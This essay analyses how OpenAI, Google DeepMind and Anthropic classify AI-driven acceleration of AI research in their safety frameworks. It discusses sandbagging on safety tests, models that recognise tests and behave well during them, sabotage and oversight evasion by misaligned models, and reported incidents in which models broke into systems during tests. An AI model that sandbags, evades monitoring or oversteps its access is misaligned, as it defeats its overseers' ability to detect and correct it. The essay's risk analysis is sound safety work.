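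Biology tests are also harder to interpret. OpenAI is retiring two older ones, partly because some early versions of the model had inferred from a label that each question had a single right answer. The Critical levels in the new tests are provisional. For two of the three tests in the table, OpenAI based these levels on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. Flat scores could mean that AI is making little progress in biological design, or that these tasks measure that progress poorly.

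A physical bottleneck can slow a danger in different ways. In the first row below, an attacker needs only a model that is 24 baseline months away. In the second, the attacker also needs 12 months in a laboratory after getting the model. In the third, half of the progress towards the model must wait for laboratory data, which arrives no faster than before.

| What stands in the way | Normal pace | Double | Five times | Months sooner at five times the pace |
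|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability alone | 24 months | 12 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| AI capability, then laboratory work | 36 months | 24 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| AI capability that depends partly on laboratory data | 24 months | 18 | 14.4 | 9.6 |

Faster AI progress brings some dangers forward more than others, depending on what each needs besides a better model. When progress is five times faster, the three dangers in the table arrive 5, 2.1 and 1.7 times sooner. The most common mistake with the multiplier claim is to assume the same factor for every danger. An argument that applies one multiplier to a whole list of threats without considering their other requirements probably makes this mistake.

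The second row also shows the limits of the laboratory objection. The attacker's laboratory work reduces the factor from 5 to 2.1, but the attack still comes 19.2 months earlier, just as it would if no laboratory work were needed. The objection is much stronger when AI developers themselves need slow experiments to make a model dangerous.

AI research can affect biology indirectly, through specialised models trained on biological data. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked AI agents to rebuild such models from published papers. According to OpenAI, a version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Rebuilding these models is AI research applied to biology, so agents' ability to do it may well improve at the pace of AI research, at least until the published data runs out.

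Models can also reduce the practical skill an attacker needs. OpenAI thinks one of the main barriers for a novice is hands-on laboratory knowledge, such as working out why an experiment failed. On one set of virology troubleshooting questions, Astra scored 56%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. Written questions can't replace laboratory tests, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its High rating. But the result makes it harder to argue that a lack of practical knowledge will stop novices.

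Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons with a different attacker in mind, a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team may already have the laboratory and the materials. If it lacks only expertise, a better model could bring its plans forward by nearly the amount in the first row.

### Whether defences would arrive sooner too

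The same research that makes AI more dangerous also makes it more useful for defence, so the danger might not grow. This objection is strongest for hacking. After Astra broke into the browser and an operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the flaws it found. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

Google considers the available defences when it recommends how well developers should protect a model from theft. For models that reach its hacking threshold, it argues that automated cyber-defence and changes in society's behaviour make very strict security unnecessary, given how much that security would slow innovation. It recommends much stricter protection for a model that could automate its research teams, because there may be no effective defence against rapidly improving AI systems in the wrong hands.

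Finding a flaw quickly protects no one until the owners of the affected systems install the fix. In September, OpenAI was still withholding the names of the products Astra had broken into because some systems might remain unpatched. How long patching takes depends largely on the owners, whose organisations may not move faster just because AI does.

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Suppose a less careful developer is six months behind at the normal pace of research and will release an equally capable model without restrictions. Defenders then have six months to find and fix flaws. If both developers move twice as fast, defenders have three months, and at five times the pace they have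 1.2. If installing the fixes takes two months, the head start is long enough at double the pace but too short at five times the pace, even if AI finds every flaw on the first day.

Faster AI could therefore favour defenders when their main delay is finding flaws, and attackers when the main delay is installing fixes. Astra's results suggest that finding flaws is quickly becoming the easier of the two tasks. However, Irregular did not see Astra succeed against any fully hardened target, so well-secured systems may remain safe for a while.

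Google points out that defences against some biological threats are difficult to build. Much of the recent work by AI companies is still preparation. OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss what would make a model Critical and which safeguards it would need. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Governments would then have to build the detection and response systems, and better AI would speed up only some of that work.

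One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model could help someone evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. Without its usual refusals, Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. Astra also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both of the test's criteria, though expert reviewers doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable. On this evidence, screening has not become much easier to evade, while hacking ability more than doubled on some tests over the same period. Defenders may therefore have more time to prepare for biological threats than for hacking, but they will need it because pathogens can't be countered with a software update.

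## Whether speed is a harm or a risk factor

Engineered pathogens and automated hacking would hurt people at any pace of AI research. Faster research changes when these dangers arrive and how well people have prepared for them. A developer writing a list of severe risks therefore has to decide whether to list acceleration separately or treat it as something that makes the other risks worse. OpenAI lists it separately, while Google describes it as a factor behind other risks. The choice affects how a developer adds up the risks, which tests it runs and when it has to stop.

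A harm is damage, such as deaths, injuries or destroyed property. A hazard is something that can do the damage directly, such as a virus or an AI system that has escaped control. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being one. On a road, broken bones are a harm, an oncoming lorry is a hazard, and driving too fast is a risk factor. A risk factor may still deserve a rule of its own, as most countries have speed limits even though speed alone injures nobody.

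### Counting a risk factor once

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to human survival in his book *The Precipice* (2020). People who study existential risk usually sort it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Ord borrowed another approach from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also estimate how many would be prevented if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself.

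*Existential risk factor*, an online reference entry that draws on Ord's book, defines the term as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord measures a factor's weight by comparing the chance of catastrophe at the factor's present level with the chance at its lowest level:

weight = P(catastrophe at the present level) − P(catastrophe at the lowest level)

Ord's best-known example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He suggests that removing this threat might cut total existential risk this century by as much as a tenth. He puts the total at about one in six, so the reduction would be up to 1.7 percentage points, which he thinks could exceed all natural risks combined.

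The same subtraction works for smaller catastrophes, including what OpenAI calls severe harm. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Danger | Chance at the normal pace | Chance with acceleration | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Cyberattack | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Loss of control | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Sum | 8% | 14% | 6 points |

Acceleration accounts for 6 points of the 14% total here. Adding a separate line for "AI acceleration: 6%" would count those points twice and raise the total to 20%, although the actual danger would be the same.

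Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total, because more than one of these disasters could happen. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 7.8% to 13.5%, so the weight is about 5.7 points. The extra line would raise the total to 18.7% by double counting, a much larger error than ignoring the overlap.

Double counting also exaggerates how much precautions can reduce risk. Returning to the normal pace would remove 6 points of risk, and eliminating loss of control would remove 9. Doing both would remove 11 points rather than 15, because both figures include the same 4 points.

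It is easy to mistake acceleration for a harm in itself in any table of AI risks that includes a row for self-improvement. The sign of this mistake is a probability or death toll for acceleration with no explanation of how people would be hurt, or with an explanation that depends on other risks, such as pathogens, hacking or loss of control.

### What to compare the present pace with

The weight given to acceleration is better measured against the pace of AI research without AI's help, which is one baseline month of progress per calendar month, because this leaves out ordinary progress. Measured against no progress at all, that weight would include nearly every danger from future AI systems, which is far too much to blame on automated research.

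How much acceleration raises the risk also depends on the period measured. In the earlier example of five steps with a 2% risk each, suppose one step normally arrives each year. Doubling the pace raises the risk in the first year from 2% to about 4%, but the total over all five steps stays the same unless haste makes each one more dangerous. A claim that acceleration doubles the risk therefore means little without a period, since the same danger may just be arriving sooner.

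Ord's formula also works badly if the slowest pace isn't the safest. He accepts that some variables raise risk over part of their range and lower it elsewhere, and AI progress could be one of them. Very slow progress might leave the world exposed to pandemics or nuclear war for longer, as economists who defend faster growth argue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% at half the normal pace, 8% at the normal pace and 9% at double. If half the normal pace is the slowest possible, the formula compares 9% with 10% and gives doubling a weight of −1 point, as though it made people safer. But slowing from double to normal would reduce the risk by a point. In a case like this, comparing each pace with the safest one is more useful than comparing it with the slowest.

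*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticising influential arguments, credits Ord with distinguishing direct threats from the factors behind them. But the critics complain that he offers several ways to judge a risk's importance and no clear way to combine them. One person could prioritise AI because it has the highest probability, while another could prioritise nuclear war because it makes other catastrophes more likely. The critics also doubt the probabilities themselves, partly because they know of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

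That doubt is worse for a risk factor, because its weight is the difference between two estimates, one of which describes a world that doesn't exist. If the 8% and 14% in the first example could each be wrong by a factor of two, the weight could be anywhere from 3 to 12 points with errors in the same direction, or from −9 to 24 with errors in opposite directions. These percentages help with checking that nobody has counted a danger twice, but they are a poor basis for deciding how fast AI research should go.

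### OpenAI's five criteria

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes an ability a "Tracked Category", with its own tests and thresholds, if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI doesn't require an estimate of the risk's probability. AI self-improvement is one of three Tracked Categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, but it fits some of the criteria much better than others.

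To count as *plausible*, a risk needs a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. For example, automated research could improve a model's hacking ability between two rounds of testing, and the developer could then release it with safeguards designed for a weaker model. Criminals could use the model to attack hospitals or power companies. Acceleration meets this criterion, although the harm in this pathway comes from hacking, which OpenAI already tracks.

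Acceleration only weakly meets OpenAI's criterion that a risk be *measurable*, which requires tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI can test whether a model fixes bugs in research code, but the result is weak evidence of how fast the company's models will improve. The same model could speed up research much more at a company with plenty of chips than at one with few. Measuring the pace directly is also hard, as METR's widely varying results for Anthropic show.

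A risk is *severe* only if there is a plausible route to severe harm "within the capability area". Acceleration fits this criterion poorly because OpenAI's biological category already covers pandemics and its hacking category covers cyberattacks. But OpenAI has no separate Tracked Category for loss of control, so self-improvement meets the criterion if its category includes that harm. To meet the criterion on its own, speed would have to cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage by some other route.

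An outcome is *net new* if nobody could have produced it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI is concerned about AI doing the research and sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for months. Acceleration on that scale would clearly be net new, even though companies could already speed up AI research by hiring people and buying chips.

The last criterion, which is the hardest to judge, requires that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Acceleration isn't *instantaneous*, since a company can run at double speed for months without anyone outside noticing. Whether it is *irremediable* depends on whether the developer can still stop. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI paused, for about two weeks, the training that prepares models for release. A pause can recover some of the lost preparation time, but not after a thief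 has copied the model's weights, a rival has released an equally capable model, or an AI system has escaped control.

Acceleration alone therefore meets two of the criteria comfortably, one weakly, and two only under certain conditions. Combined with loss of control, it easily meets the severity criterion and comes much closer to being irremediable.

### Why OpenAI tracks an indirect danger

OpenAI has a secondary list, called Research Categories, which seems to describe acceleration better. It covers abilities that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, and abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. An example of the second kind is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test and could thereby hide dangerous knowledge of biology.

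Acceleration closely matches that description. OpenAI worries that, at the Critical level, risks could emerge too quickly for its oversight to find them. It therefore seems that the company should have grouped self-improvement with sandbagging.

Whether OpenAI puts a risk on its main list can depend more on whether the risk can be measured than on how directly it kills. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from that list to the Research Categories, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. OpenAI explained that the necessary knowledge is classified, that attackers face large physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can study the threat fully outside a classified setting.

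OpenAI's earlier framework had a broad category called Model Autonomy, which covered self-improvement as well as a model's ability to carry out long plans unaided and to copy itself and gather resources. In a note on the 2025 changes, OpenAI says it separated self-improvement because it considers rapid acceleration "a distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" with consequences that are hard to predict. It left the other two abilities off the main list because it thought its accounts of how they could cause harm were not yet mature enough.

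This reason is incomplete because it repeats three of the five criteria without explaining why an indirect danger belongs on the main list. OpenAI also calls the acceleration "hard-to-track", which is in tension with the criterion that a tracked risk should be measurable. It says it has separate tests for self-improvement, but those measure a model's ability better than the resulting pace of research.

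The two thresholds provide a more convincing reason. OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes High capability as something that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which is almost a definition of a risk factor, and Critical capability as something that could introduce unprecedented ones. Self-improvement might first make known dangers worse and later create its own, once people can no longer follow or correct the process, so OpenAI could reasonably track it from the start. The argument would then depend heavily on loss of control and much less on pathogens or cyberattacks arriving early.

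### Google's risk factor

The clearest wording is in Google's framework, which says that machine learning research capabilities may be "a substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for several pathways to severe harm, through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. Treating these capabilities as a risk factor avoids double counting because each harm stays under its own heading.

Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach its research thresholds than for models that reach any of its misuse thresholds, even though it treats faster research as a risk factor rather than a direct threat. The levels below roughly follow RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights.

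| Google's threshold | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Hacking | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | 4 |

A model that reaches either a misuse threshold or a research threshold needs adequate safeguards before Google releases it externally. If it reaches a research threshold, it also needs them before high-risk use inside the company, which makes sense because a company speeds up research mostly by using models internally. In both cases, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

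A risk factor can be a large danger even though it acts indirectly. In the invented example, acceleration's 6 points exceed the 5 points for biological attacks and cyberattacks together. People sometimes overlook this and conclude that acceleration needs no threshold because it is "only" a risk factor.

### How OpenAI classifies self-improvement for regulators

Companies also have to classify self-improvement for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model makers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI uses the same four risk categories for both: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement appears under loss of control rather than as its own category. The framework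 lists it with misalignment and deception as something from which that risk may emerge.

Because of this classification, the tests don't measure how fast AI is improving. OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. A model in the middle tier can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. A model in the top tier outperforms leading experts at most complex projects, and people watching it can't rule out that it is evading their control. Honest, closely supervised models could speed up research fivefold without meeting the middle tier's condition on avoiding detection.

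The document also mainly covers models that OpenAI releases. It covers some internal use, but only for risks that come from a model evading oversight, so an obedient, unreleased model that made research much faster would seem not to be covered.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm in this document includes risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework, but acceleration may be harder to fit under this definition because the harm is tied to a single incident. An attack that succeeds because six months of preparation were lost would count as an incident, but the lost time alone would not.

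OpenAI says it designed the document to meet baseline legal requirements. The document is good evidence of how one large developer classifies self-improvement for regulators in California and Europe, but this would be the legal classification only if both jurisdictions accepted OpenAI's approach. On this reading, self-improvement is a source of risk, and a regulator who wanted to monitor the pace of AI research would need another rule.

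OpenAI seems to want such a rule. Five days after it published its compliance document on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), it released a proposal for US federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists threats such as hacking, biological misuse and problems with alignment, and separately reports early signs of recursive self-improvement. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to treat self-improvement as "an urgent priority". CAISI would develop standards for independent assessments so that policymakers could keep monitoring self-improvement. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release.

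### The case for a separate category

The strongest argument for a separate category is that no other category measures the pace of AI research. A biological test shows what a model can do today, so a developer could run every such test properly and still not learn that the next generation would arrive in four weeks instead of twenty. Each testing team could estimate the pace for its own field, but they would all need much the same evidence about research staff, computing power and how much work AI is doing. It makes more sense for one group to collect that evidence and warn the others.

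This argument supports setting a threshold for acceleration, but not assigning acceleration its own probability of catastrophe. Similarly, drivers need to monitor their speed even though deaths caused by speeding are already counted as deaths from collisions.

Losing time to prepare can also be a reason to act before any other threshold is near. If safeguards for biological risks take a year to prepare, a developer that waits for a worrying result on a biological test may already be too late, and a warning based on the pace of progress could come earlier. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and worries that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. A developer that tested only for known weapons could miss this broader danger.

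Speed could also do some harm by itself. Suppose AI will eventually replace the jobs of 20% of workers, and an economy can retrain and re-employ 2% of its workforce each year. If the change takes ten years, retraining keeps up. If it takes two years, only 4% have found new work by then and 16% are still unemployed. Retraining and re-employing them takes another eight years. The technology and the number of lost jobs are the same in both cases, so the extra unemployment comes from the pace.

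Damage of that kind could easily reach hundreds of billions of dollars in a large economy, and listing it separately would not double-count anything. If its probability were 1% in the earlier example, the total would rise from 14% to 15%, whereas counting acceleration's full weight again would add 6 points.

But this argument gives little support to OpenAI's category. Slow adoption of AI might spread the job losses over many years. OpenAI also doesn't mention unemployment in its reasons for tracking self-improvement. It handles political persuasion outside the framework, partly because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it could say the same about mass unemployment. A sudden shift in the balance of power, which Anthropic fears, might be a better example of harm from speed itself.

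There is therefore a good case for giving AI research acceleration its own threshold, mainly because someone needs to measure the pace of research and act on it early. There is little reason to count acceleration separately when adding up expected harm, except for the disruption that isn't counted under other harms.

### What each classification changes

The classifications lead to different duties for a developer.

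| How the developer classifies self-improvement | What it has to assess | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Tracked Category | The model's ability, before each covered release, and the pace of progress | Strong security at High; at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's Research Category, if it moved self-improvement there | Periodic reviews while researchers develop better tests | More research and published summaries where feasible, with no automatic halt |
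| Google's cross-cutting risk factor | The model's ability and Google's own research progress | Stronger security, and a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
| OpenAI's legal category, as a source of loss of control | Independence, deception and unauthorised action | No release if the remaining risk is too high; no test of pace |

The halt at Critical is the biggest difference between OpenAI's two lists. Below that level, tracking self-improvement has a smaller effect. At High, OpenAI requires strong security for self-improvement, but for biology and hacking it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. Google requires adequate safeguards for release and high-risk internal use but not for further development, so its classification doesn't bring a comparable halt.

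OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra because the model reached the Critical level for hacking, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even before the company confirmed that finding, it had begun checking every token, or small piece of text, that Astra processed when using tools. According to Constantin, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it. A self-improvement category would have the same weakness if staff failed to notice that research was speeding up.

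The classification also affects when a developer can allow faster research. Suppose better alignment methods reduced the chance of losing control to 1% at any pace. In the invented example, acceleration would then add 2 points of risk instead of 6, and a developer that treated it as a risk factor would have reason to speed up. A developer with a fixed 6% entry would still be holding back because of a danger that had mostly gone. If a new model instead made biological attacks much easier to prepare, acceleration would become more dangerous even at the same pace, and a developer watching only the pace would not notice.

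## Whether the category duplicates misalignment

When OpenAI explains its safety measures to regulators, it lists self-improvement under loss of control, next to misalignment and deception. This grouping invites the objection that a separate category is unnecessary. If people fear automated research mainly because misaligned AI systems could shape their successors, a developer that tests properly for misalignment has already dealt with the danger, and a second threshold would add work without improving safety.

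The objection relies on the claims that misalignment causes nearly all the danger from automated research and that tests for misalignment are good enough to catch it in time. The companies' own policies give the first claim some support. In 2025, Anthropic planned to respond to its research threshold largely by making a case about misaligned goals, and in 2026 Google put the two subjects into a single chapter. But all three companies have rearranged these categories since the start of 2025, and each has ended up with a different design.

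### How the companies have split and merged the two

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* divided its threshold for automated research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

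At the lower level, Anthropic required security against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It also required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. At the higher level, Anthropic expected to need such a case too, along with security against state attackers. It kept both levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May.

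Misalignment had no threshold of its own in either version. Anthropic mentioned AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk that might lead it to refine the policy. Research ability was therefore the sign that misalignment was worth a formal argument. That makes some sense, because a model that can do a junior researcher's job unaided could also do it badly on purpose. But an argument about misaligned goals wouldn't show whether governments had enough time to prepare for what the research produced.

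The duplication objection is therefore strong against Anthropic's 2025 policy. It is much weaker against Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and lists automated research separately from sabotage by misaligned systems. Anthropic now justifies the research threshold on the grounds that automated research could upset the balance of power and make other threats arrive early, and neither reason requires a misaligned model.

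In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category and kept only self-improvement on its main list, because it considered accelerating AI research a distinct risk. Sandbagging would help a misaligned model hide what it can do, but no level of sandbagging ability automatically triggers safeguards.

Google moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* had separate chapters on machine learning research and misalignment, and described the misalignment chapter as exploratory and "illustrative only". It set out two levels of instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model reached the first level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It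 reached the second if Google still couldn't rule this out while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) combined the chapters in April. It dropped the second level of instrumental reasoning and kept the first almost word for word, renaming it "Stealth and Situational Awareness". That level is now a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Above it are the two research thresholds, at which Google thinks misalignment, misuse and structural risks may become severe.

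Google doesn't directly explain why it merged the chapters. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that it did so because the two risks could cause harm in similar ways and need similar safeguards. In the 2025 version of the framework, which makes the connection clearer, Google DeepMind warned that models good at research might be better able to undermine human control, and might tempt companies to use them more widely and so take more risk. It also warned that outsiders could misuse such models to build other powerful AI unsafely, even if the original models were perfectly aligned.

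### Four combinations of alignment and speed

One way to test the duplication objection is to vary alignment and speed separately. AI systems are "aligned" here if they pursue the aims their developers intended, whether or not those aims are good. AI progress is "fast" if its rate is at least double the baseline. If accelerating AI research and misalignment were the same risk, aligning AI systems would remove the danger from speed.

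| AI systems and progress | Main danger that remains | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's threshold | Google's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, slow | Misuse, with the usual time to prepare | Chemical and biological weapons | Biology and hacking | Misuse levels |
| Aligned, fast | Misuse with less time to prepare, concentrated power, instability, weak oversight | Automated research | Self-improvement, but its test of pace requires five times the 2024 rate | Acceleration of AI research |
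| Misaligned, slow | Sabotage, and hidden flaws passed on to later models | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | None on the main list | Stealth and situational awareness |
| Misaligned, fast | All of the above, with less time to find the flaws | Both of Anthropic's thresholds above | Self-improvement | Both of Google's levels above |

The thresholds for misalignment measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A fully aligned model could reach Google's stealth level, and Google would then look for evidence about the model's tendencies. The table therefore shows which threshold would alert a developer to each danger, though a test can still miss the danger.

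Rapid AI progress could be dangerous even if the models are aligned. An aligned model can still help a criminal if the developer's filters fail, and filters designed for the last model are more likely to fail when the next one arrives early. A thief could also retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. The owner of an aligned system could use a large lead to gain power over everyone else, and alignment could make this problem worse because a loyal system would carry out its owner's plans more reliably. Rivals who feared this might act rashly.

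Oversight could weaken too. Suppose an aligned model recommends a new training method and gives honest reasons that are too complicated for anyone to check in the time available. If the method has an unforeseen flaw, the next model may be misaligned even though neither the developer nor the first model intended any harm. A developer that relied on the first model's good results would learn of the problem only after training the next one.

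A misaligned model could commit sabotage even if AI progress had not sped up, because sabotage depends more on access than on speed. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code months before the company declared that it had met its research threshold. A model with that much access could leave a weakness in security software or distort the results of a safety experiment. Slow progress gives people more time to find the damage, but they still have to look for it.

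The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial example of this case, since the harm didn't depend on how fast OpenAI's research was moving. Whether it counts as misalignment is debatable, because a model that pursues a test's goal too aggressively is different from one with secret aims. Either way, a threshold for self-improvement would be a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

The duplication objection is about the case where AI is misaligned and progress is fast, which is probably the most dangerous of the four combinations. Even here, a developer who cared only about misalignment would need to know how quickly one model leads to the next. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of finding a hidden flaw in every six months they spend studying a model, and each model normally works for 12 months before it helps to train its successor. They then have a 75% chance of finding the flaw in time.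 At double the pace they have six months and a 50% chance, and at five times the pace they have 2.4 months and about a 24% chance. If AI also sped up the investigation, these chances would fall less.

Invented figures can illustrate how far the objection could be right. Each of the four combinations has a share of 100 possible futures and a chance of catastrophe.

| AI systems and progress | Futures out of 100 | Chance of catastrophe in each | Contribution to total risk |
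|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, slow | 55 | 1% | 0.55 points |
| Aligned, fast | 25 | 4% | 1.00 points |
| Misaligned, slow | 5 | 10% | 0.50 points |
| Misaligned, fast | 15 | 30% | 4.50 points |
| All | 100 | | 6.55 points |

Misaligned systems account for about three quarters of the total risk here, so the objection would be right about where most of the danger lies. A perfect test for misalignment would still miss the 25 futures in which systems are aligned and progress is fast, which contribute about 15% of the risk. The disagreement is about the 4% in that row. If fast progress with aligned systems were no more dangerous than slow progress, the figure would be 1%, and a research threshold would be useful mainly as a warning about misalignment. Anyone defending the objection has to argue for that lower figure by explaining why fast progress wouldn't make theft, misuse and the abuse of power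 more likely.

### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its 2025 policy still applied, and the company relied on research ability to signal misalignment. It therefore had to decide whether the model could do everything an entry-level researcher could. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't, but said the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

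When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine how a misaligned model could do harm and what would stop it. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, even though it still judged the model to be below the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would probably have changed little else. Anthropic's policy required the same level of security for AI R&D-4 as for its lower biological threshold, and the company had already adopted that level in 2025 because of biological risks. The main remaining requirement was the affirmative case about misalignment, and the sabotage report covered much of the same ground. Anthropic was in effect no longer waiting for a difficult yes-or-no judgement about the threshold before doing the useful work.

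Supporters of merging the categories can point to this decision, because a question about research ability led to a report on misalignment that answered both concerns. Anthropic also found a simpler trigger, since it is much easier to judge whether a new model is clearly better than Opus 4.5 than to judge whether it can replace a junior researcher.

But the report covered only sabotage. If Opus 4.6 had been perfectly aligned and had doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would have correctly reported little risk of sabotage, but would still have needed to ask whether its security and biological safeguards could keep up. The decision is therefore good evidence that a developer should examine misalignment before its research threshold is clearly met, but little evidence that this is enough.

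### What later reports did

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy behind it. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports that each cover all its deployed models. By August, the reports also covered unreleased models, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic's staff used heavily. The reports assessed automated research separately from misalignment in high-stakes settings, so Anthropic could reach different conclusions about the two.

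Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a long argument about misalignment in several steps. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in general without Anthropic knowing. It also considers misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. These include monitoring how staff use the models, reviewing code and confining models to restricted computer systems.

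Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if a model were severely misaligned in general. It thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. For example (these figures are not Anthropic's), a 2% chance of general misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail would give a 0.8% risk of catastrophe. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the risk would be 4%.

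Four kinds of evidence support that crucial claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic designed training to produce bad results, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. For two of these, Anthropic claims only that they make general misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but these could fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do this more often than it believes.

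Faster research would weaken this argument further, because experience with earlier models is less useful when a new model is several steps ahead of them. Anthropic concedes that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. That review could find errors, but it can't settle whether people should trust Claude.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's reasons included an incident it had disclosed in June, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. SC Media describes this risk as a category of smaller hazards, while Anthropic's chapter on misalignment is about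 catastrophes, so the new rating may not apply to the whole chapter.

The incidents still help in judging the duplication objection. Anthropic raised the rating because of how its models had behaved, while publicly estimating that AI was less than doubling the speed of research, so the two assessments were measuring different things. METR also described the research threshold as an early warning, so a model could cross it while the catastrophic risk was still low.

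The difficulty with Opus 4.6 has also returned. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the research threshold in November, it added, Zinner reports, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it found that the threshold had been met. Under the 2025 policy, a finding like that would have called for a case about misaligned goals. Such a case would still be worth having, but it wouldn't have addressed the reason for the finding, which was speed.

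Google later kept the two questions apart even after joining the chapters. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) placed both under loss of control but gave each its own overall assessment. Google did publish a finding on research for this model. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and although AI was automating some parts of research, people remained involved. Google still looked separately for signs of misalignment such as cheating and overreach, where a model goes beyond what people asked of it.

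### Sharing safeguards without sharing a threshold

Merging the categories has advantages. Google recommends strong security for models that are good at research, and the same protection that stops a thief from copying a model also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company's systems. Monitoring how AI is used inside a company can reveal sabotage and show how much research the AI is doing. Both kinds of danger can arise before a model's release, so the same staff need access to the same records. A company that ran two unconnected programmes would waste effort, and one team might miss evidence that the other had.

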